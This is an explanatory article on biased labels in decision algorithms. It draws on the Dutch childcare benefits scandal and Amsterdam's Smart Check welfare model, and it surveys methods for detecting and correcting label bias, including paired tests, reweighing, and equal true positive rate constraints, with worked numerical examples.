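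Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries, asked organisations whether they had checked their models for bias. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. In Rotterdam, outsiders tested the model instead. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to get the training data, the model file and the code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

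Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search for these summaries from 391 employers. They found 18 summaries and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

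In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a properly conducted audit under this law can miss a biased label, because the audit compares only how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how highly it scores them. The American health algorithm would have done well on such an audit.

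The common claim therefore holds for most of the cases that became famous, but nobody knows whether it holds for the rest. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that some organisations put consequential models into use without testing them for bias.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to pay money back. In 2013 the benefits department of the tax office began using a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors.

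The fullest account of the model is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare, and gave each application a score from 0 to 1. Every month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score.

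One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In the scorecard for May 2018, it was worth either 8 points or −1 point. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to produce a high one. Nationality is somewhat relevant to eligibility, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used nationality as a crude proxy, when the office could have used a less intrusive check.

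A high score could delay payment and lead to a demand for documents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the office could then reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a late contribution. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some couples divorced. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

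Amnesty International describes the model as one part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid interpretation of them, and pressure on the office to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Even with an unbiased model, the same process would still have ruined people, though perhaps different ones.

People who dealt with the tax office reported the suspected bias. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven took their concerns to the regulator. The regulator received the first tip in April 2017, four years after the model came into use. The tip alleged that the office was recording applicants' second nationalities in spreadsheets and checking non-Dutch applicants more often.

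In July 2017 the tax office denied both allegations in writing. Its benefits director withdrew the denial in April 2019, saying it had been incorrect or incomplete. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen: "We were misled several times."

The regulator could establish the facts despite the denials because it had the legal power to demand documents, question staff and inspect computer systems on site. It obtained eight scorecards covering March 2016 to April 2019, which showed that the nationality indicator was in use until October 2018. They also showed that part of the suspicion was wrong, since the model treated people with a Dutch and a second passport simply as Dutch, although the office had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities. The office dropped the indicator because retraining showed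 that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because of a finding of discrimination.

The scorecards proved that the model used nationality, but not how much more often the whole system of checks and penalties affected people of foreign origin. Statistics Netherlands found that almost half of the parents recognised as victims were born abroad, but that figure means little without the share of all applicants who were born abroad.

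The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) obtained the necessary data after dozens of people complained to it. *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) explains that the institute received a first set of records in summer 2021 and the rest in February 2022. Its staff had to analyze them at the tax office, on that office's laptops. In September 2022, nine years after the model was introduced, the institute concluded that the tax office's methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably more often than other people. The tax office then had to prove for each complaint that it had not discriminated.

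By then the cabinet had fallen (January 2021) and the regulator had fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator now doubts the legality of more than 50 other tax office algorithms. The tax office considers it an exaggeration to call them illegal.

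### Amsterdam looks for bias before launch

A developer can find bias before a model does harm, as Amsterdam showed with Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports published its analysis in 2025.

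The model used 15 features, none of which referred to nationality, ethnicity or sex. The city first ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model on four measures.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
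| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the first three measures the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it looks biased against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' existing process had different biases. It wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

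The City of Amsterdam then reweighted the training examples to offset the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap nearly disappeared. Before the pilot, the city stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

From June to August 2023, the model screened all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it in November.

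Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The training data came from past investigations, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged about 7% of recipients. That mismatch could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot lasted only three months. The test on old applications had not predicted how the model would behave on new ones. The city found this out because it tested again during the pilot and had decided beforehand what it would count as bias.

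### Comparing outcomes, and comparing labels

The Dutch institute and Amsterdam both compared outcomes by group. This test uses a list of decisions and each person's group to measure the gap in outcomes between groups. An auditor who also wants to know which decisions were wrong needs reference data, which in Amsterdam came from the city's own investigators. Checking decisions against that data would miss any prejudice the investigators shared with the caseworkers who produced the training labels. The result also depends on the choice of measure, as the table shows.

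A second test compares the label with another measure of the same target concept, as in the study of the American health algorithm. It shows whether people with the same label also match on the other measure, which must be available for at least a sample of people. The test can fail because both measures share a fault or because the data are noisy.

Suppose managers rate their staff without bias, but only 80% of the variation in ratings reflects real ability and the rest is luck. Average ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. Someone with a very high rating has probably been lucky, so the best guess of their ability lies part of the way back towards the group's average. For people rated 70, average ability is

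A: 60 + 0.8 × (70 − 60) = 68

B: 50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66.

An auditor with an accurate test of ability would find that B's members score lower than equally rated members of A, and might wrongly conclude that the managers favoured B. The auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging the difference between rating and test score over everyone in each group, which here gives zero for both.

Another safeguard is to compare in both directions. The health study found that Black patients were sicker at the same score and had lower costs at the same level of illness. Noise could partly explain the first finding, because Black patients were sicker on average, but it would raise their apparent costs at the same level of illness.

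### Changing only the name

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, as Joe Collier did at St George's. Any difference between the two decisions measures the effect of that signal. The auditor doesn't need to know who deserved to succeed, because both applications have the same merits.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used a version of this method on American employers in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names in response to some 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with names common among white Americans got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for names common among Black Americans. A developer who plans to train a model on past callbacks could use such an experiment to learn whether the labels are likely to be biased, but not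 to identify which ones are.

With true pairs, only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman. Both applicants succeed in 200 pairs and both fail in 710. In the remaining 90, the man alone succeeds 60 times and the woman alone 30 times. If sex made no difference, the 90 would split like coin tosses, about 45 each, with a standard deviation of √90/2, or about 4.7. A count of 60 is more than three standard deviations above 45, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

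A developer can run a paired test with almost no effort by changing one field and comparing the model's scores. On the Dutch benefits model, changing nationality would have immediately exposed its use as an indicator. But paired tests miss bias that works through proxies the auditor leaves unchanged. On Amsterdam's model, the same test would have found nothing because nationality was not an input, yet non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

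These tests can also measure more than the effect of race, since a name may suggest a person's class or age too. Outsiders can run them only where they can submit invented cases, and sending fake benefit claims to a tax office, for example, would be a crime.

### Tracing where the data came from

Sometimes auditors find the evidence in documents, by checking who recorded each label, for what purpose and under which rules, and who is missing from the data. The answers show where bias could have entered. In Amsterdam, they revealed that the labels were investigators' past judgements and that, as the city admitted, investigators could interpret the label subjectively, which no calculation on the dataset would have shown.

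Tracing cannot measure how much bias got in, and it depends on the records people have kept. The Dutch tax office said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but it had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm only the later years. In July 2013 the benefits department had also ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality, to look for organised fraud. The employee responsible had deleted the queries, citing privacy rules. One result survived in a colleague's own files or mailbox, but the regulator could not establish how often the office had run the counts or what it had done with them.

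### Measuring bias from the dataset alone

A curator may have poor documentation, no second measure and no way to submit test cases. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ask what such a curator can learn from the dataset itself. They first added bias to seven datasets, five of them tables of records and two of them collections of medical images, to study which kinds of bias do the most damage.

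They either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged. The next table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, averaged over ten runs. "Adult" is a set of American census records from 1994, which the model uses to predict who earns more than $50,000.

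| Data and groups | Nothing added | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, white and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime rates by area, white and other | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
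| Employment, white and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German loans, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the women from the Adult data hardly changed the gap, but flipping 20% of their positive labels widened it as much as removing all the women. In the table's eight comparisons, removing the whole group made the gap significantly larger in only two, while flipping 20% of the positive labels did so in four.

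A likely reason is that the features predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can apply what it learns from men to women. Where a feature means different things in different groups, as in the heart-attack example at the start, missing records should matter more. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they suggest using the data for testing models before using any for training.

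They also report that once 20% of the positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training may be better for it. The gap was smaller when the group was left out in six of the eight comparisons, but several of these differences were tiny, and most were smaller than their standard deviation across runs. The clearest difference was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06, for unmarried people in the Adult data.

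Flipped labels did the most harm in datasets with strong proxies. To measure proxy strength, the researchers trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features and calculated its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in the employment data. When a model can infer sex from the other features, it can learn from the false labels to lower its predictions for women alone. Otherwise, the false labels lower its predictions for men as well, and the gap stays small.

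To detect label bias, the researchers propose a measure called *separation difference*. It uses the same kind of ranking, but now the model ranks people by how likely they are to have a positive label. For example, suppose a model ranks:

- a man labeled positive above a woman labeled negative 90% of the time
- a woman labeled positive above a man labeled negative 70% of the time
- a man labeled positive above a man labeled negative 85% of the time
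- a woman labeled positive above a woman labeled negative 79% of the time

The first two figures differ by 20 points and the last two by 6. The separation difference is the average of these two gaps, 13 points. A high value means that the model is worse at distinguishing the disadvantaged group's positives from its negatives, which is what false labels would cause. When the researchers flipped labels, the measure rose in nearly every dataset, though barely in COMPAS. It hardly changed when they removed people or added proxies instead. Calculating it doesn't require correct labels.

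However, a group can also be hard to separate when its labels are correct. Suppose 40 of 100 women are able, the application form identifies them perfectly, and assessors fail 8 of them at random. The record then has 32 positives and 68 negatives, and 8 of the negatives look just like the positives. A model can't distinguish those 8 from the positives, so its highest possible AUC for women is (60 + 8 × 0.5)/68, or 0.94, instead of 1. Now suppose that the assessors were right, only 32 women are able, and the other 8 have equally good applications but lack something that the form doesn't cover. The record and the AUC are the same as before. A high separation difference is therefore a reason to investigate the labels, but it can't show by itself that they are wrong.

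Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no threshold for how high is too high. Their starting datasets already contained bias. They call their test data "unbiased" only because it is a random sample of each original dataset, with no bias added. The COMPAS labels, for example, record arrests, so they miss crimes that led to no arrest. The experiments therefore measure the damage done by adding bias to data that already contained an unknown amount.

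### Searching for individual wrong labels

Separation difference gives one number for a whole dataset. Two studies from 2026 try to identify individual suspect labels so that someone can check them.

One approach is to ask which training examples push a model into mistakes. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this but takes far too long. An *influence function* estimates the answer from a single trained model. The effect of giving training example *j* slightly more weight on the error for test example *k* is approximately

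−∇*L*(*k*) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*j*).

Here ∇*L* describes how the error on an example changes as the model's internal settings change, and *H* describes how the average training error curves around the current settings. A positive result means example *j* increases the error on *k*. A wrongly labeled example should have this effect on similar test cases.

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used influence functions to look for false labels among handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST. They relabeled 20% of the 9s in the training data as 4s, about 1,190 images, and calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the model misclassified. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. A reviewer would have had roughly 1,100 flagged images to check, about 40 of them correctly labeled.

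The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. False labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misread X-ray the researchers examined, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. If a fifth of all the images had false labels, three or more out of ten would turn up by chance about a third of the time. The real share was lower, because only positive labels were changed, so chance is a less likely explanation, but one X-ray is still weak evidence. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the method did worse partly because they calculated *H* for only the network's last layer, a shortcut they took because the network had 11 million settings.

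A bigger obstacle to using the method on historical bias is that the search starts from test cases the model gets wrong, so somebody has to know the right answers for those cases. These experiments left the test labels untouched. If the same assessors had labeled both the training and test data, false training labels would have looked useful because they would have helped the model match false test labels. The group with false labels was either the digit 9 or the patients with fluid, so the study did not test whether the method can find errors concentrated among women or Black patients.

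Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, try to detect label bias without having correct labels. They study segmentation, in which annotators trace the outline of something in an image, such as a skin lesion. Annotators may draw looser outlines on some groups' images than on others'. The researchers divide the images into parts and have a model predict the outlines in each part after training on the others. They mark a pixel as suspect if the model assigns it to a different class than the annotator did, with a probability at least as high as the average it gives that class for pixels annotated as belonging to it. They then compare the rate of suspect pixels between groups, and count how many are places where the annotators seem to have drawn too much and how many where they seem to have drawn too little.

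Parikh and colleagues call the results proxy estimates, because the model could be wrong rather than the annotators. The method should also work worst when the bias is most consistent. If annotators draw every outline too loosely for one group, and the model can recognise that group, it will learn to draw loose outlines for it too. Its outlines will then match the annotators', and few pixels will look suspect.

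## Correcting labels, weights and targets in decision data

Developers can rarely check every label, so most corrections change the data as a whole. Each depends on an assumption about what the record would look like without the bias. Some need only a weak assumption but remove little of the bias. Others could in theory recover the right model from a biased record, but only if a strong assumption is true.

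### Deleting the group

The simplest step is to delete the field that shows which group people belong to. This requires no assumptions about which labels are wrong, but it leaves all the wrong labels in the data. A model trained on that data often still discriminates, because other features are proxies for the group. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) calls this the "redlining effect".

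In the earlier example, the record lists 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A as qualified and 240 of 1,000 from group B. Suppose 90% of A live in the north of a city and 90% of B in the south, and the assessors treated people from the same group alike wherever they lived. The record then lists 384 of 1,000 applicants in the north as qualified (360 from A and 24 from B) and 256 of 1,000 in the south. A model given only the district predicts 38.4% for the north and 25.6% for the south, so its average prediction is 37.1% for A and 26.9% for B. Removing group membership from the data has reduced the gap between the groups from 16 points to 10.

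Deleting the district too would close the gap, but real datasets have many proxies, and some carry information the developer needs. Ceccon and colleagues found that the other features in the Adult census data predict a person's sex well.

A developer who deletes group membership from the data can no longer measure the gap between groups or correct it in other ways. Kamiran and Calders's methods use group membership to prepare the training data, but the finished model doesn't need it to make predictions.

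### Replacing the label

A developer who has a better measure of the target concept can train on that instead. This assumes that errors in the new label depend less on people's group than errors in the old one. In the American health algorithm, using chronic conditions instead of costs as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk patients.

Which measure is better depends on why the old label was wrong. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) distinguish three causes in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*. Sometimes the label stands for a different concept, as costs did, and the remedy is to choose another label. Sometimes it stands for the right concept, but the instrument works less well for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.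 A developer who wants to predict oxygen levels needs readings from a different instrument. Sometimes the label is a human judgement, and the developer can ask for new judgements from people who cannot see which group each person belongs to.

These causes can overlap. For example, using promotions as a label for skill replaces skill with a different concept, and promotions also depend on managers' judgements.

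### Reweighing

When no better label exists, a developer can keep the labels and change how much each example counts in training. Kamiran and Calders call their version *reweighing*. An example from group *s* with label *y* gets the weight

*w*(*s*, *y*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*s*, *y*).

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore get more weight.

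In the example, half the applicants are from B, 32% of all applicants have a positive label, and 12% are both from B and positive. B's positives therefore get a weight of 0.5 × 0.32 / 0.12, or 1.33. By the same formula, B's negatives get 0.89, A's positives 0.80 and A's negatives 1.13. After weighting, B's 240 positives count as 320 and A's 400 also count as 320, so the positive rate is 32% in both groups.

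That figure is the average of the two recorded rates. If 400 people in each group are qualified, the groups' rates are now equal but too low, and the method has damaged A's labels, which were correct. If the record was right, the weights understate A by 80 people and overstate B by 80. The weights would give the right totals if the assessors had passed 80 unqualified people from A and failed 80 qualified people from B. That could happen if the college had exactly 640 places and the assessors gave 80 of B's places to A.

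Kamiran and Calders also propose a more intrusive method called *massaging*, which changes labels outright. A preliminary model ranks the applicants. The developer then turns the highest-ranked negatives in B into positives, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in A into negatives. Closing the gap takes

0.16 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 80

changes in each group, so the totals come out at 320 again. Massaging concentrates the changes on borderline cases, where the authors think discrimination is most likely. If the assessors failed even B's strongest applicants, the ranking could still help to find them, but the 80 people demoted in A would lose their places for nothing.

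The choice of correction depends on the facts of the case, as the three examples that Kamiran and Calders use to motivate their work show. In the first, an employment bureau's records favour white men for senior jobs. In the second, interviewers visit different hospitals, and some are quicker than others to describe a patient as anxious. In the third, a bank uses ethnicity as a proxy for whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage. The labels are wrong in the first two cases. In the third they may be right, but Kamiran and Calders would still change the model because they regard such profiling as illegal and unethical. Reweighing treats all three cases alike, and it is easy to apply without considering the difference because the open-source toolkit AIF360 includes it as a ready-made function.

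### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows *f*, the share of B's qualified applicants whom the assessors failed, doesn't need to assume that the groups are equal. If *f* is 0.4, the 240 recorded positives are 60% of the true number:

240 / (1 − 0.4) = 400.

The other 160 are among the 760 recorded negatives, which leaves 600 true negatives. The developer can give B's positives a weight of 400/240 (1.67) and its negatives a weight of 600/760 (0.79). A's labels stay as they are.

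| | In the record | After reweighing | After correcting for *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| A, unqualified | 600 | 680 | 600 |
| B, qualified | 240 | 320 | 400 |
| B, unqualified | 760 | 680 | 600 |

These weights restore the totals but are only approximately right for particular types of applicant. Suppose 60% of applicants of some type are qualified, but the record lists only 36% of those in B as qualified. A model trained with the weights would predict 54% for them, while dividing the unweighted model's prediction by 0.6 gives exactly 60%. Both methods assume that the assessors missed the same share of qualified people of every type. If the assessors failed everyone from certain schools, either correction would raise the scores of applicants from other schools, who didn't need it.

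The correction also needs a reasonably precise estimate of *f*. If 21 of 100 failed applicants pass a blind examination, chance alone means *f* could be anywhere from about 30% to 47%, which puts the corrected number of qualified applicants in B between 343 and 456. Examining more people narrows that range, whereas reweighing gives a single figure, 320, however little is known about the assessors.

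### Assuming the smallest possible distortion

Without an outside estimate of the error in the labels, a developer has to infer it from the recorded data and an assumption about the truth. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) assumes that unbiased labels exist and satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, such as equal selection rates. It also assumes that the labelers were trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as they could be, given the amount of bias they contain. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

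For equal selection rates, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same number for everyone in a group. Multiplying the odds back recovers the truth, and a developer can do this by changing the weights of positive and negative examples. The right number is unknown, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a model with all weights equal.
2. Compare the share of each protected group that the model selects with the share it selects overall.
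3. If a group's share is too low, increase the weight of its positive examples and reduce the weight of its negative ones.
4. Retrain the model with the new weights and go back to the second step. The authors did this 100 times.

If B is the only group the developer lists as protected, and the model can treat the groups separately, the search raises B's rate to A's 40% and leaves A's unchanged. This result is correct if the assessors failed 40% of B's qualified applicants, but wrong if the record was accurate.

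Assuming that bias halved the odds also implies that it hurt borderline applicants from B more than outstanding ones. Halving the odds reduces a 95% true chance of being qualified (odds of 19 to 1) only to 90%, but reduces a 60% chance to 43%. This describes assessors who recognise outstanding people from any group but don't give borderline applicants from B the benefit of the doubt. If the assessors instead missed 40% of qualified people of every type, the recorded rates would be 57% for the outstanding applicants and 36% for the borderline ones. The two kinds of bias need different corrections, and finding out which is closer to the truth would require testing the assessors.

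Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the unbiased ones, except that some kinds of people count for more than they should. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model gets closer to the unbiased labels as the data grow, though the guaranteed rate is slow. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(4 + 2*D*)), where *n* is the number of examples and *D* the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as much data. They give a better bound for data whose features vary together, and real performance may be much better than either bound.

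On five standard datasets, the algorithm left a smaller gap in selection rates than two competing methods. In data on crime rates by area, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. But an error here means any disagreement with the recorded labels, so nobody can tell how many were mistakes and how many were corrections.

The true labels were known in one experiment. Researchers relabeled a random 20% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as 2s. A model trained on these labels recognised 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.0% for the reweighted model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. However, the researchers had set the algorithm's target by specifying that 10% of digits should be 2s, and people disagree about the equivalent figure for college applicants.

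*A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) later tested Jiang and Nachum's method, with less encouraging results, on synthetic data whose known true labels had been deliberately biased. The method reduced the difference in error rates between groups from 0.51 to 0.06, but its accuracy on the true labels was 60%, no better than with no correction. A model trained on the true labels reached 72%, as did Anchlia and Choi's own method, which estimates each person's true label and trains on the estimates. Their method assumes that the true labels are unrelated to group, and the synthetic data came from the same earlier work as the model they used, so the comparison probably favours their method.

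### Requiring equal true positive rates

Another option is to leave the data alone and restrict the model. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when requiring a model trained on biased labels to have the same true positive rate in both groups will make it the most accurate model possible on the true labels. This may seem unlikely to work, since the developer has to calculate those rates from the biased record.

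In a new example, each group has 600 applicants. In both groups, the best possible model would accept 300 people, of whom 200 are qualified, and reject 300, of whom 100 are qualified. The assessors then fail 40% of B's qualified applicants at random. Among the 300 people in B whom the best model would accept, the record shows 120 as qualified and 180 as unqualified, so a model trained to match the record does better by rejecting all 300.

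The best model still has equal true positive rates against the recorded labels. It accepts two thirds of the recorded positives in each group, 200 of 300 in A and 120 of 180 in B. A model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in A too for the rates to be equal. The table counts how often each option's decisions differ from the recorded labels for the 300 strongest applicants in each group.

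| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 100 | 180 | 280 | Yes |
| Accept A, reject B | 100 | 120 | 220 | No |
| Reject both | 200 | 120 | 320 | Yes |

The restriction rules out the option with the fewest recorded errors, and the best remaining option is the right answer. In effect, A's correct labels outweigh B's biased ones.

There is a limit to how much bias this can overcome. Let *r* be B's share of the population and *η* the error rate of the best possible model. When the only problem is that assessors fail qualified people in B, Blum and Stangl's condition is

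(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*f*) − *η*] > 0.

In the example, *r* is 1/2 and *η* is 1/3, so the condition holds as long as *f* is below 0.5. Above that, a model that rejects everyone would have fewer recorded errors than the best model. The condition is easier to meet when the disadvantaged group is small. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds even if the assessors fail nearly every qualified person in B.

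Blum and Stangl also consider data from which some people are missing, and find cases where requiring equal true positive rates works and reweighting does not. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 250 are qualified. In B, assessors fail half of the qualified people, and two thirds of the unqualified people never enter the data. B's data then has 125 positives and 375 negatives, so 25% are positive, the same as in A. Reweighting changes nothing because these rates already match. But half of B's qualified people are labeled negative, and with slightly more bias a model would reject all of them. Requiring equal true positive rates can still recover the best model.

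The method no longer works for biased labels if a developer also requires equal false positive rates, because the qualified people whom the assessors failed count as false positives when the model accepts them. Similarly, *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily makes calibration on the true labels unequal.

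Blum and Stangl assume in their proof that the two groups have equal base rates, that the best model is wrong equally often in both, and that assessors fail qualified people at random. They also ignore the limits of finite data. If any of these assumptions is false, the restriction may push the model in the wrong direction. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) warn that carelessly imposing fairness on biased data can do at least as much harm as good.

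### When the error rates are unknown

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at an event held with the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a method for cases where nobody knows how often the labels are wrong. It assumes that the examples come from an unbiased population and that errors then entered the labels at a different rate in each group. Many unbiased populations could have produced the same data, so the method looks for the model whose worst result across those possibilities is as good as it can be, an approach called *minimax*.

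Liou shows that this is the same as minimising a "corrected risk", which equals the observed error minus a correction given by an explicit formula. The last example shows how the correction works when the error rate is known. Accepting all of the 300 strongest applicants from B produces 180 errors according to the record, but 80 of those people are qualified applicants whom the assessors failed, so the corrected number is 100. Rejecting all 300 produces 120 recorded errors and 200 real ones. Accepting everyone is therefore the better option after the correction, although the record favours rejecting everyone. When *f* is unknown, the minimax method has to choose a model without knowing the size of the correction.

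Liou tested the method on semi-synthetic data, which researchers typically make by adding known errors to real records. Measured against the unbiased labels, the method was more accurate and fairer than a model trained without correction. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is not demanding, because an uncorrected model is bound to do badly when the labels contain the kind of error the method is designed to correct. A harder test would use real assessors' decisions and a blind re-examination of the same applicants.

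### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The loss of accuracy that many studies report when a model is made fairer can be an artifact of biased labels, because accuracy usually means agreement with the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders, for example, derive a trade-off in which accuracy falls in proportion to each reduction in the gap between selection rates.

Suppose 400 people in each of the original groups of 1,000 are qualified, but the record lists all 400 in A and only 240 in B. Measured against that record, a model that classifies everyone correctly appears to make 160 mistakes in 2,000, for an accuracy of 92%, while a model that copies the assessors gets 100%.

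In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this on data whose bias they controlled. They took COMPAS records of reoffending, treated the labels as correct, and selected a sample in which both racial groups reoffended at the same rate. Then they biased the labels and trained several models on them. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate than an ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the original labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. Results were similar on synthetic data.

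They also ran the experiment on COMPAS records in which the groups' rates differed. When there was little label bias, making the models fairer reduced their accuracy on the original labels. The fairer models were more accurate only when the bias was large enough.

A second experiment tested what happens when positive examples from the disadvantaged group are also missing from the training data. Reweighing and a similar correction overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The researchers designed a method that avoided this problem. It trained the model on the biased labels but also penalised it for giving the two groups different average scores in a separate, unlabeled sample. That sample represented the population, so the missing examples did not affect it. A college could try something similar if it kept every application form, including those it never graded.

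When the groups differ on the true labels, a developer who requires equal selection rates still has to give up some accuracy. As shown earlier, if the college's record is right, even a perfect model has to make 160 mistakes to select equal shares of both groups. If the college allows a gap of 8 points, the model can select 36% of A and 28% of B, with 80 mistakes. Requiring equal true positive rates adds no mistakes for a perfect model, because it selects every qualified person in both groups, but can add some when the model is imperfect.

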